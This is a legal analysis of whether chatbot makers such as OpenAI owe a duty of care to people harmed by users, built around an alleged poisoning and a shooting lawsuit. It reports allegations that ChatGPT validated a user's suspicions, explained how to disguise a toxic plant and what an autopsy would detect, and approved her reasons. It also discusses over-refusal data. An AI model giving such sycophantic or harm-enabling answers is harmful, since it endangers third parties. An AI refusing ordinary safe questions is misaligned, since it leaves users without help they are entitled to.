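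### Bystanders and defective products

A separate line of cases protects bystanders under strict product liability. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a nearly new car crossed the road and hit another vehicle, and the plaintiffs argued that the car's drive shaft had come loose. The California Supreme Court held that the people in the other vehicle could sue the manufacturer under strict liability, just as the owner could.

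The court also suggested that bystanders should, if anything, have more protection than buyers, because a buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable manufacturer, while someone in an oncoming car can do neither.

*Elmore* could let Gates avoid much of the argument about *Rowland*. If a court treats ChatGPT as a product and finds its design defective, it should not matter that his wife was the user.

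But a loose drive shaft injures whoever is in the way, without anyone deciding to hurt them. The alleged defect in ChatGPT could have reached Gates only through his wife's decisions. A similar problem defeated the family's strict liability claim in *Modisette*. The court accepted that the claim did not depend on a duty of care, but rejected it because the driver, not the phone's design, had caused the crash in the legal sense. *Elmore* helps Gates by establishing that a bystander may sue, but it does not resolve the problem of his wife's part in the harm.

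### Strangers harmed by someone else's response

To address that problem, Gates needs cases in which a defendant's words led one person to injure another. The best-known California case arose from a radio contest. In July 1970, the Los Angeles station KHJ sent a disc jockey around the city in a red car and offered cash to the first listener to reach him and meet a condition, such as answering a question. Two listeners, aged 17 and 19, chased him along a freeway at up to 80 miles an hour. One of them forced another car onto the central divider, killing the driver.

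The driver's widow and children sued, and a jury awarded them $300,000 against KHJ and one of the teenagers. Writing for a unanimous court in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.*, Justice Mosk (1975) upheld the verdict against the station. KHJ had no connection with the driver, but it owed him a duty because its broadcasts had created the danger by encouraging young listeners to race each other on public roads.

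KHJ pointed out that the contest had never caused an injury before. Mosk rejected this argument because a rule that required an earlier accident would leave the first victim without a remedy. This helps Gates because OpenAI may say it had never heard of a user poisoning a spouse with ChatGPT's help. Under *Weirum*, Gates would not need to show an earlier poisoning if the general danger was foreseeable.

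The alleged encouragement in Gates's case was in one respect more direct than KHJ's, because the station addressed everyone listening, while ChatGPT allegedly responded to one woman's fears about one man over several months. But speed was essential to KHJ's contest, whereas ordinary use of a chatbot does not involve harming anyone. Mosk stressed that the contest bore little resemblance to everyday business, such as a shop advertising a limited sale. OpenAI would argue that ChatGPT is everyday business, which is true of most conversations with it.

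The cases also differ in intent. The teenagers in *Weirum* drove badly while trying to win a prize, whereas Gates alleges that his wife wanted to kill him. Mosk applied the rule that another person's "innocent or negligent" reaction does not excuse a defendant whose fault lay in provoking it. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of the common law, extends the principle to intentional crimes where the likelihood of the crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. That gives Gates a respectable argument, though the court in *Weirum* did not have to go that far.

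*Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1997, may be a closer precedent on deliberate crime. Several school districts had written glowing references for Robert Gadams while allegedly knowing of complaints about sexual misconduct with students. Another district hired him, and a 13-year-old student said he molested her. The court held that the writers could owe the student a duty even though she had never seen the references, because a misleading reference of this kind created a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury to students.

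Gates, too, alleges that someone hurt him after a defendant gave another person harmful information. But the duty in *Randi W.* concerned misleading statements, and ChatGPT's answers about poisons may have been accurate. He would have a stronger argument based on messages in which the chatbot allegedly confirmed that he was spying on his wife or planning to leave her with nothing, if he can show those statements were false. Even then, the cases would differ because the school that hired Gadams was deceived and had no wish to harm anyone, whereas Gates accuses the person who received ChatGPT's answers of poisoning him.

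### Snapchat's speed filter

The closest parallel involving software is a Georgia case about Snapchat, a photo and messaging app. Its Speed Filter let users add their current speed to a photo or video. On 10 September 2015 Christal McGee drove into the back of Wentworth Maynard's car at 107 miles an hour, severely injuring him. Maynard and his wife said that McGee had just told her three passengers she wanted to reach 100 and post it on Snapchat. They sued McGee and the app's maker, Snap.

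The lower courts dismissed the claim against Snap. Georgia's Court of Appeals reasoned that a manufacturer's duty to design safe products did not cover people injured by someone else's intentional misuse of a product. In March 2022 the Georgia Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to two. In *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.*, Justice Colvin held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to choose a design that reduces the risks it can reasonably foresee. Who was using the product and whether they were misusing it help to show what was foreseeable, but neither automatically removes the duty.

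Several older Georgia decisions supported this. One involved a woman who fell against a ski exercise machine that nobody was using, and another involved a person who became ill after washing the clothes of someone who worked with asbestos pipes. Colvin concluded that the Maynards were making a conventional claim about a dangerous design and were not asking Snap to control how McGee drove.

The Maynards alleged that Snap designed its products to encourage a "game" of using the filter while driving at 100 miles an hour or more, knew drivers were doing this, and knew of at least one earlier crash involving a driver on Snapchat. Snap cited its warning to users not to "Snap and drive" as a defence, but the court treated the warning as part of the evidence that Snap could foresee the danger. OpenAI's rules against using ChatGPT to harm people could likewise be treated as evidence that it could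 foresee such harm.

The court's treatment of app updates could matter even more to Gates. Because Snap kept updating its app after releasing the filter, the court allowed that the Maynards might be able to rely on what Snap had learned since the release. OpenAI also changes its models and safeguards after release. The alleged conversations lasted almost three months, so Gates might be able to use evidence of what OpenAI learned during that time, in addition to what it knew when it launched GPT-4o.

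*Maynard* is still a limited victory for non-users. The court decided only that the Maynards had alleged enough to establish a duty, and sent the case back for the Court of Appeals to consider whether the filter's design had legally caused the crash. It also applied Georgia law, under which the duty depends mainly on foreseeability, whereas a California judge must consider the wider list of policy reasons in *Rowland*.

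The comparison weakens further when the misuse is a planned poisoning. McGee was reckless in trying to get a high number on her screen, whereas a poisoner intends the injury. The Speed Filter also did only one thing, and the Maynards could plausibly say that it rewarded dangerous driving whenever someone used it to show off. ChatGPT answers questions on almost any subject, so Gates has to identify a fault in its general design that made violence more likely.

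Courts have often ruled for manufacturers when someone used a product to commit a deliberate attack. Colvin discussed several such cases in a part of the opinion that did not win majority support. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal court in New York found that the maker of Tylenol had no duty to use more tamper-resistant capsules after a fatal poisoning. Other courts rejected claims over a drain-cleaner attack and a fertiliser bombing.

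Gates can distinguish all three, because a capsule, a bottle of drain cleaner and a bag of fertiliser do not encourage anyone to do harm. Colvin distinguished Snapchat from the iPhone in *Modisette* on similar grounds, because nobody had alleged that Apple induced reckless driving, whereas the Maynards said that Snap had encouraged it. This distinction may be the most useful point for Gates. It suggests that he should present ChatGPT's alleged agreement with his wife's suspicions as the central defect, and the information about poisons as making that defect more dangerous.

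Goldman, in *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*, called the *Maynard* decision "troubled, and troubling". He predicted a wave of similar lawsuits and worried that every internet service would face claims when criminals misused its tools. Chatbot cases have borne out part of that prediction. But under *Maynard*, companies have several chances to defeat weak claims, including by showing that the particular risk was unforeseeable or that the design was reasonable. Justice Sarah Warren pointed out in a separate opinion that a company may have to pay for a good deal of litigation before it can do so.

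### Who argues for the duty in chatbot cases

Most of the pressure for a duty to non-users comes from plaintiffs' lawyers, most prominently Edelson PC, whose clients include the Adams estate. The firm argues that AI companies can be liable when their chatbots contribute to homicide, stalking or mass violence, as well as suicide. It earns a fee only if its clients win, so it has an interest in a broad duty.

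When the firm filed the Adams case, its founder, Jay Edelson, told Courthouse News that AI had helped to target public figures, police officers, relatives and neighbours. The list supports foreseeability, since an angry or deluded user might well fixate on such people. But it also makes the number of potential plaintiffs very large, which a judge worried about the burden on OpenAI could hold against his argument.

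Other lawyers expect foreseeability to become easier to prove. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), because the California cases are coordinated, plaintiffs will describe the harm as a known and documented risk, and companies will struggle to claim they could not have known. That seems right about suicidal and delusional users, who account for most of those cases, but it helps Gates less because Judge Seeborg distinguished danger to users from danger to others.

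Support from scholars is less specific. In a 2024 RAND report, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey argued that AI developers already have the ordinary duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. They acknowledged considerable uncertainty about how courts would apply that duty when a third party misuses a model. Ayanian's March 2026 article for a Minnesota law journal, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, includes the Adams and Soelberg killings among its examples. He expects the negligence claims to depend on causation and does not treat duty as a separate obstacle. That may be hasty for a case brought by a non-user, where the duty itself is in dispute.

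### Whether California or North Carolina law applies

Gates's best California precedents could be irrelevant to his case, because a California court does not automatically apply California law to an injury in another state.

The choice matters most for his product claims. North Carolina has barred strict liability in such cases since 1996, and under the same statute a plaintiff who says a design was dangerous usually has to show that the manufacturer unreasonably failed to adopt a safer, practical alternative. In California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Gates would have a much easier case if OpenAI had to justify GPT-4o than if he had to show how the company should have built it.

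North Carolina law might also defeat his negligence claim. In *Durkee v. C.H. Robinson Worldwide* (2011), people injured by a truck driver sued the maker of a texting system in his cab. A federal court dismissed the claim, partly on the ground that North Carolina did not recognise a manufacturer's duty to people who were not using its product. Colvin found this reasoning unpersuasive in *Maynard*, but that case was decided under Georgia law. *Durkee* does not bind a California court or North Carolina's own courts, and Gates can argue that the federal court misread North Carolina law. If the court was right, OpenAI may owe non-users a duty of care in California but not in North Carolina.

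Gates faces a further risk under North Carolina law. In most negligence cases there, a plaintiff whose own carelessness contributed to the injury recovers nothing, whereas California only reduces the damages. If Gates suspected poison when he fell ill in July, OpenAI could ask why he was still consuming drinks within his wife's reach in August. Reports conflict about when his suspicions began, and the timing could affect whether he recovers anything.

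California courts choose between two states' laws in three steps:

1. They ask whether the laws differ on the particular issue.
2. If so, they ask whether each state has a real interest in applying its own law to these facts.
3. If both do, they apply the law of the state whose policy would suffer more from being set aside.

OpenAI would have to raise the issue and show that North Carolina's law is materially different. The statute makes this easy for strict liability. It is harder for the duty to non-users, where the company might have little more than *Durkee* to cite.

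At the second step, Gates would argue that North Carolina has no good reason to protect a California company from a North Carolina resident. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), the family of a Mexican man killed in a California car crash sued the California drivers. Mexican law limited the damages, but the California Supreme Court held that Mexico had no interest in reducing what its residents could recover from Californians. It applied California law, which would deter dangerous conduct in the state. Gates can say that OpenAI made its decisions about GPT-4o in San Francisco and that California has an interest in deterring bad ones.

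OpenAI has a good answer in *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). Terry McCann was exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma in the 1950s, from a New York company's boiler, and later moved to California. An Oklahoma statute barred his claim because too much time had passed. The California Supreme Court applied the statute, reasoning that Oklahoma could set the terms for companies doing business there, including those based elsewhere. OpenAI would say that North Carolina made a similar choice when it abolished strict liability, and that this choice should protect every company whose products people use in the state.

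If both states have a real interest, the third step may depend on where the judge thinks the wrong took place. In *McCann*, California had no connection with the boiler or the exposure, and the court gave great weight to Oklahoma's authority over events within its borders. OpenAI would emphasise the conversations and drinks in Charlotte, while Gates would point to the design of the model in San Francisco. He could add that OpenAI's own terms of use apply California law to disputes with users, so the company can hardly claim to have planned its business around North Carolina's rules.

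Gates seems to have the stronger argument on strict liability because his defendant, unlike McCann's, is at home in California. But *McCann* is the more recent decision, and a judge who reads it broadly could reasonably rule against him on this point. *Modisette* partly helps him because the court applied California law to a crash in Texas, but the family in that case still lost.

The judge can also choose the law issue by issue, for example applying California law to the design of ChatGPT and North Carolina law to Gates's own conduct. A ruling for one plaintiff would not necessarily settle the question for others. Suzanne Adams died in Connecticut, which does allow strict liability in product cases, so OpenAI would have less to gain from arguing against California law in her case than in Gates's.

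## The view that a maker is not responsible for crimes users commit

The opposing view is that a poisoner is responsible for choosing a victim, obtaining the poison and putting it in a drink, and that a company whose chatbot answered some questions beforehand has not wronged the victim. If Cheryl Gates did what her husband alleges, he has a claim against her for battery, which doesn't require a new duty of care.

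The argument also relies on ChatGPT being a general-purpose product. People use it for medicine, gardening, chemistry homework and marital advice, and OpenAI cannot tell in advance which of its hundreds of millions of users will attack someone, or whom. If OpenAI owed a duty of care to everyone a user might decide to hurt, it would owe one to almost everyone alive.

Under this view, a company can still be liable to its users, or for deliberately helping a criminal. But it is not liable to a stranger merely because a criminal found its general-purpose tool useful.

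### OpenAI's motion in the Florida State University case

In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss Vandana Joshi's lawsuit over the shooting in Tallahassee. It argued that it could not have known what the shooter was planning and that it had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The argument about knowledge depends on how ordinary the questions looked. Joshi's complaint says that the accused student, who has pleaded not guilty, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, which students also ask when they want to avoid a queue at lunch. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argued that the chatbot seemed to have given neutral information in reply to questions "not obviously asked with murderous intent". OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, similarly said that ChatGPT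 "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (quoted in Martin, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, 2026).

Joshi's answer is that the conversations taken together revealed the plan, according to *Alleged FSU shooter was ‘co-conspiring’ with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges* (Waagmeester, 2026). This is more persuasive for some questions than for others. Authorities say that the chatbot also gave information about guns and ammunition, and told the student that an attack can get more media attention if children are involved. A student might ask about lunchtime crowds just to plan a meal, but that explanation is less plausible if the same person also asks about ammunition and press coverage of shootings. Even so, a criminology student might ask about two of these three topics.

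OpenAI's argument is also narrower than the test a court would normally apply. A federal court in Florida would most likely apply Florida law, under which a defendant owes a duty if its conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" to others. The Florida Supreme Court set out that test in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), and the test depends on whether the general type of danger was foreseeable. OpenAI might have been able to foresee that some users would plan shootings even if it did not know what this student intended. Its ignorance of his plan is a much better defence to the claim that it should have warned someone than to the claim that it designed ChatGPT badly.

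The traditional rule on the duty to warn favours OpenAI. In Florida, as in California, a business generally has no obligation to control its customers or warn the people they might hurt, unless it has a special relationship with the customer or the potential victim, such as a therapist has with a patient. Joshi says ChatGPT should have had guardrails that would let someone know when police may need to investigate a "specific plan for imminent harm to the public", Martin reported. OpenAI can reply that no court has placed that obligation on the maker of a consumer product, and that a subscription does not create a special relationship.

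Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has filed an opposition arguing that free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct. No ruling on the motion had become public by early December 2026. A decision would not bind the judge in San Francisco, but if OpenAI won, it would probably cite the decision in its response to James Gates.

OpenAI would have to adapt the argument about knowledge, because the questions in Gates's complaint look more suspicious together. His wife allegedly complained to the chatbot about one man for months, asked about poison, and asked whether an autopsy would reveal it. OpenAI can still say that no employee read any of this, but it could less easily argue that someone reading it would not have guessed what might be wrong.

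### Acts and omissions

Negligence law distinguishes acts, which make someone's position worse, from omissions, which fail to make it better. A person who pushes a stranger into a lake is liable for the consequences, but a passer-by who sees the stranger drowning generally has no duty to help, however easy a rescue would be.

Many people find it shocking that a passer-by has no general legal duty to prevent harm, but such a duty would have no obvious limit, because many people could have prevented almost any given injury. It would also let courts decide how people should spend their time and money. A duty to avoid adding to a danger is narrower because it applies only to those who have done something to add to it.

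The leading modern case in California is *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). Three women said their coach had sexually abused them when they were teenage athletes. They sued him, the sport's governing body, and the United States Olympic Committee, arguing that the two organisations should have protected them. They asked the court to find a duty by weighing the *Rowland* factors, such as foreseeability and moral blame.

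Justice Kruger, writing for the California Supreme Court, held that the factors cannot create a duty to protect someone from a third party. A court has to proceed in two steps:

1. It asks whether the defendant had a special relationship with the victim or the person who caused the harm, or whether some other circumstance gave it a duty to protect the victim.
2. If so, it uses the *Rowland* factors to decide whether policy reasons justify limiting or removing that duty.

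The athletes' claim against the governing body survived because a lower court had found that the body could control the coach through its registration rules. The Olympic Committee could regulate the governing body but had no direct control over coaches, so it had no duty to protect the athletes. Their suffering may have been just as foreseeable a result of the Committee's failure to act, but under *Brown* the claim failed before foreseeability was considered.

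*Brown* could remove most of the advantage that Gates gets from *Rowland*. If OpenAI's conduct was an omission, he can't start from the general duty and must show a special relationship. He had no relationship with OpenAI. His wife had one as an account holder, and OpenAI could suspend her account much as a sports body can suspend a coach. But OpenAI did not give Cheryl Gates authority over her husband, as a sports body gives coaches authority over children. A judge would have to stretch the existing categories to treat an ordinary account as a special relationship.

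### Whether a tailored answer is an act

Gates will therefore want to present the case as being about what ChatGPT wrote. The chatbot composes a new reply to each message, using what the user has already told it. If a woman describes her marriage, it can write new text about her husband, whereas a shop that sells a chemistry textbook doesn't even choose which page the buyer reads.

The Florida plaintiffs make the same point but also allege omissions. Joshi's lawsuit refers to OpenAI's "actions and omissions", Waagmeester reported, and Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* faults both the answers ChatGPT gave and its failure to refuse, flag or report the conversations. Pleading both is sensible, but the same event can easily fit either description, because every harmful answer is also a failure to refuse.

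Courts usually distinguish acts from omissions by looking at the defendant's conduct as a whole and asking whether it created or increased the risk. A driver who hits a pedestrian because he did not brake is not considered a bystander, even though he failed to act, because he was driving the car. On this approach, the lack of a safeguard in a product that a company designed and released counts as part of the design rather than as an omission.

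California's AB 316, a law in force since January 2026, bars developers from defending themselves by saying that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It largely rules out any argument by OpenAI that no person at the company wrote the replies. OpenAI could dispute whether the law applies, because Gates sued after it took effect but over earlier events. The law also still lets companies argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it.

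OpenAI's better reply is that producing new text is not enough to make it responsible, because the text must also make the victim less safe. If ChatGPT supplied facts that Cheryl Gates could have found in a library, OpenAI would say it added nothing to the danger. Whether it did is mainly a question of causation.

The reported exchanges in Gates's case do not all support the same conclusion. In the one about the toxic plant, his wife allegedly said she feared he might feed it to her. On OpenAI's reading, the chatbot helped a frightened woman, and the company's only possible fault was failing to see through her story, which resembles an omission. But the reply reportedly also covered how someone might disguise the plant. That information could help a frightened woman know what to look out for, but it would be more useful to a poisoner. Including it looks like an act, although perhaps a reasonable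 one if the story was believable.

The answer about the autopsy is harder for OpenAI to defend. The chatbot allegedly told her, "you're asking it for exactly the right reason," though it could not have known her reason. This is hard to describe as a failure to intervene, because the chatbot volunteered its approval when a cautious person would have wondered why someone afraid of being poisoned needed to know what an autopsy would find. However, the sentence gives no practical help to anyone, and a pharmacist might say something similar to reassure a nervous customer.

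If the chatbot produced the "personalized plan" that Law360 quotes from the lawsuit, the distinction would cause Gates little trouble, because drawing up a plan to hurt a particular man is an act under any definition. But the phrase is his lawyers' description, as is the claim about step-by-step details that the radio station 102.5 The Lake reported. The exchanges quoted in news reports contain no such plan. The judge would accept the allegation as true when ruling on a demurrer, but a jury would want to see the messages.

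OpenAI's failure to close the account sooner, call the police or warn Gates is an omission under almost any interpretation. Gates therefore probably has a good response to *Brown* about what ChatGPT wrote, but only a weak one about these failures. The good response may be enough for his negligence claim to survive a demurrer, because a demurrer in California cannot remove only part of a claim. If the claim includes one valid theory based on an act, the whole claim goes forward, and OpenAI would have to challenge the theories based on omissions later.

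### Guns and phones

OpenAI can also point to manufacturers that were not held liable for much more obviously dangerous products. On 1 July 1993 a gunman killed eight people and wounded six at 101 California Street, an office tower in San Francisco. He used two semi-automatic pistols made by Navegar, a Florida company. Survivors and victims' relatives said that Navegar was negligent in selling the general public a weapon particularly suited to mass killing, and in advertising it in ways that would appeal to criminals. One advertisement promoted the gun's resistance to fingerprints.

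In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), the California Supreme Court reversed a Court of Appeal decision that had allowed the negligence claim to proceed. OpenAI could argue that the maker of a chatbot is surely not responsible for a poisoning if the maker of those pistols was not responsible for a massacre.

The comparison is weaker because a statute helped Navegar win. In 1983, California's legislature barred claims that a gun was defective because its benefits did not outweigh its potential to injure. The court held that the plaintiffs were making this barred claim and calling it negligence. It was concerned that juries would otherwise decide, case by case, which lawful guns a company could sell to the public, a decision the legislature had already taken away from them. The court did not decide that manufacturers in general owe nothing to victims of crime.

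No similar statute protects chatbot makers. In 2002, soon after *Merrill*, the legislature repealed the gun statute and added a sentence to section 1714 saying that the design, distribution and marketing of firearms are not exempt from the duty of ordinary care.

A different part of *Merrill* helps Gates because his evidence is stronger. The plaintiffs in *Merrill* had no evidence that the gunman had ever seen Navegar's advertisements, so they could not show that the marketing had influenced him. Gates has screenshots of the messages ChatGPT allegedly sent his wife, which are evidence that she read them, but he still has to prove that they changed what she did.

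*Modisette v. Apple* is a better precedent for OpenAI because no special statute decided it. On Christmas Eve 2014, the Modisette family's car had slowed in traffic on a Texas motorway when a driver using FaceTime on his iPhone hit it at about 65 miles an hour. The crash killed their five-year-old daughter, Moriah. Apple had applied in 2008 for a patent on technology to lock some of a phone's functions while its owner was driving, and the family argued that Apple should have used this technology.

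The court did not recognise a duty even though Apple knew of both the danger and a possible remedy. This could help OpenAI, which also has systems for detecting violent conversations. If a company with a safeguard always owed strangers a duty to use it, the company might be better off not inventing one.

The court in *Modisette* weighed the burden on Apple and the consequences for the community, as well as the weak connection between Apple's conduct and the crash. Passengers use phones lawfully in moving cars, and a lock that could not distinguish them from drivers would affect them too. An Indiana appeals court had raised a related concern in *Williams v. Cingular Wireless* (2004), when it compared a duty not to sell phones to careless drivers with a duty to stop selling safe cars because someone might drive them negligently. If a court held one company liable for a distracted driver, it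 would need a reason not to hold the makers of everything else that drivers look at liable too.

Gates's best answer is that ChatGPT's output depends on what the user writes, whereas FaceTime worked the same way for careful and reckless drivers. OpenAI can therefore make ChatGPT respond differently to dangerous conversations without switching off a feature for everyone. This makes the argument that safeguards will inconvenience innocent people weaker for ChatGPT than for FaceTime, though it still applies.

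### How far liability could reach

Judges have long worried about limitless liability. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a New York case about careless accountants, Benjamin Cardozo warned against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A widely used chatbot could lead to many lawsuits even if misuse were very rare. For illustration, if one user in a million committed a violent crime each year after a relevant conversation, a chatbot with 500 million users would be connected with 500 crimes a year, some with many victims.

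The United States Supreme Court showed similar caution in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul said that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the group by letting it use their services. The court unanimously rejected the claim, noting that terrorists also use mobile phones and email. The federal law against aiding terrorism requires plaintiffs to show more than carelessness, so the decision does not settle a negligence case. But it does support the idea that offering the same service to everyone is different from helping one bad customer.

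For a California judge, the most relevant precedent against holding OpenAI responsible is probably *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023). A construction worker in San Francisco allegedly caught COVID-19 because his employer ignored health rules, and his wife then caught it from him and became seriously ill. The California Supreme Court agreed that her infection was foreseeable but held that employers had no duty to prevent infections in workers' households, because it feared that lawsuits over such a common virus would overwhelm businesses and the courts. Seven years earlier, the same court had allowed household members to sue over asbestos. Together, the cases show that foreseeable harm to a worker's family does not guarantee a duty when the number of possible plaintiffs is very large.

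A duty would not make OpenAI pay for every crime, because a plaintiff would still have to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness contributed to the injury. Also, Cardozo was writing about financial losses, which can spread through an economy from a single mistake, while Gates alleges a physical injury to one person.

The comparison with *Kuciemba* is closer, but it is hard to show where someone caught a virus, whereas chatbot conversations are recorded. Courts could use those records to dismiss weak claims early. They could also limit the duty to people the user had identified in the conversation, which would cover Gates and exclude most of the public. But that limit would also exclude people like Joshi's husband, who died in an attack on a crowd.

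Some experts doubt that many successful claims will follow. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told A&E Crime + Investigation's *Can AI Companies Be Held Liable for Crimes Their Users Commit?* (2026) that the chances of "any real liability" for AI companies were low because of the place AI has acquired in public life. Eugene Volokh of the University of California, Los Angeles said the question had "no simple, general answer". He thought criminal punishment of a company was very unlikely, though conceivable if someone knew of a risk and ignored it in a grossly unreasonable way.

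### The cost to people with lawful reasons to ask

A company that fears lawsuits from people who never used its chatbot can protect itself by making the chatbot refuse more questions. The chatbot may then turn down harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones, which researchers call over-refusal. This may be the most sympathetic argument on OpenAI's side, because over-refusal would harm users who have done nothing wrong.

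Many people have legitimate reasons to ask about poisons and dangerous doses. American poison centres handle about two million cases of human exposure a year, mostly accidents, in which someone needs to know quickly whether a berry, a cleaning product or a second dose of medicine is dangerous. Nurses and carers ask about drug interactions, and novelists ask how a character might die. Anyone who really fears a violent partner has an urgent reason to ask the question that Cheryl Gates allegedly used as a pretext. If the chatbot treated that person as a suspect, it could leave a victim of abuse without help, and a report to the police might reveal to the abuser that she had sought it.

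Refusing safe questions because they contain alarming words is a real problem. For a 2023 test called XSTest, Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that resembled unsafe ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python program. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused far fewer while still turning down most of the dangerous questions in the test. These are old models, but the difference between them suggests that over-refusal depends heavily on how a company trains its model and is not an inevitable result of caution.

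Gates's best reply is that a duty of reasonable care would not require ChatGPT to refuse questions about poison. It could still explain the symptoms of poisoning, give the number of a poison centre, and tell a frightened spouse how to preserve a suspicious drink and contact the police. None of this would help a poisoner much. Information on how to disguise a substance or what an autopsy would miss is different, because someone trying to stay alive rarely needs it. If ChatGPT withheld that information, novelists might lose some realistic detail, but this matters much less than preventing a death.

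OpenAI itself has moved in this direction. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a training method called safe completions, which trains the model to give the most useful answer it can within safety limits, instead of choosing between full help and refusal. Gates could use this as evidence of a practical alternative design, particularly because the release came between the two alleged poisonings. His wife was using the older GPT-4o. OpenAI would reply that better methods take time to develop, and that improving a product should not make a company liable for earlier versions.

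Even a well-designed model will give some help to people who lie carefully, and will sometimes give too little to honest people who ask odd questions. OpenAI's position is strongest here, because jurors will see the one user whose question preceded an injury and none of the people who asked similar questions innocently. Judges can reduce that bias, but not eliminate it, by telling jurors to weigh the design's benefits to everyone.

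### Whether legislatures should draw the line

OpenAI's supporters can argue that elected lawmakers should strike a balance this difficult. A legislature can hear from poison centres, police, domestic violence charities and AI companies before setting a rule. It can also specify exactly when a company must report a user and protect companies that comply. A court has to rely on the facts the parties bring, and its decision applies to past conduct.

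Florida's attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI, wants a law imposing heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. OpenAI could ask why Florida needs such a law if companies are already liable. The attorney general could answer that fines and monitoring go well beyond what an injured person can obtain. *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute article, describes Florida's lawsuit as a model for other plaintiffs and a message to legislators about which harms to prohibit. If so, the litigation may help produce the statutes that OpenAI's supporters say courts should wait for.

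A bill in Congress, S. 2937, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims of chatbot harms sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. California passed a chatbot law in October 2025 that requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit sexually explicit material shown to minors. Both measures protect users, so OpenAI can argue that the legislature considered the dangers of chatbots and chose not to create duties to anyone else. The legislature's silence is weak evidence of that choice, though, because lawmakers often deal with the most publicised danger and leave the rest to the courts.

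Gates can also argue that a judge who applied section 1714 to OpenAI would be following a general rule that California's legislature enacted. Lawmakers could change the result if they disliked it. They have both expanded and limited liability for gun makers. California removed its special protection for them in 2002, and three years later Congress passed a federal law that blocks most lawsuits over the criminal use of guns.

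Waiting for legislators to act is a problem for people who are already injured. Jay Edelson, whose firm represents the Adams estate, told A&E Crime + Investigation that legislators "go slower than technology". He has an obvious interest in keeping the matter in court, but new laws on civil liability do usually apply only to later events. A statute passed in 2027 would probably do nothing for Gates, who says that someone poisoned him in 2025.

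## The view that a duty begins when the company knows of a threat

A chatbot company could have no general duty to protect strangers and still have to act once it learns that a user threatens a particular person. People who hold this middle position accept that OpenAI cannot protect everyone its users might hurt, but they think a company that reads a plan to kill a named woman must not just close the account and tell nobody.

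A duty that begins when the company knows of a threat would keep the number of possible plaintiffs manageable, because few conversations contain a threat against someone identifiable. It could also cover OpenAI's omissions, which under *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* are the weakest part of James Gates's case. But it is hard to decide when a company "knows" something that only its software has processed.

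Lawyers use "failure to warn" for two different complaints. The first is about product warnings, which a manufacturer may have to provide so that users understand the dangers. The Adams and Soelberg estates say OpenAI failed to do this. The second is about a duty to warn a target, which means alerting the threatened person or the police. A notice on ChatGPT's screen saying that it tends to agree with its users might have helped Cheryl Gates, but it would not have helped her husband, who never saw the screen and, by his account, needed someone to tell him to be careful what he drank.

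### *Tarasoff* and the therapist's duty

The model for this position is a California case. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. Poddar didn't name her, but Moore could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff.

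Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, then let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior ordered staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court allowed their claim against the therapists to go forward. Justice Tobriner held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient seriously endangers someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This might mean warning the person, telling the police, or taking other steps. He answered the objection that therapy depends on confidentiality by writing that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins."

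However, the duty in *Tarasoff* also required a special relationship. The campus police knew of the threat too, but Tobriner held that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no such relationship with her or with Poddar. Anyone relying on *Tarasoff* against OpenAI therefore has to show that a company's relationship with its user is more like a therapist's with a patient than a police officer's with someone he detains once.

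Justice Mosk, who had written the *Weirum* opinion a year earlier, agreed with the result only in part. He would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually predicted violence, because he doubted that the profession had reliable standards for predicting it. Later law also narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The court found no duty to warn because the offender had not threatened any particular child.

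California's legislature narrowed the therapist's duty again in 1985. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, a therapist is liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists therefore no longer have to infer danger from a patient's general behaviour. A therapist meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

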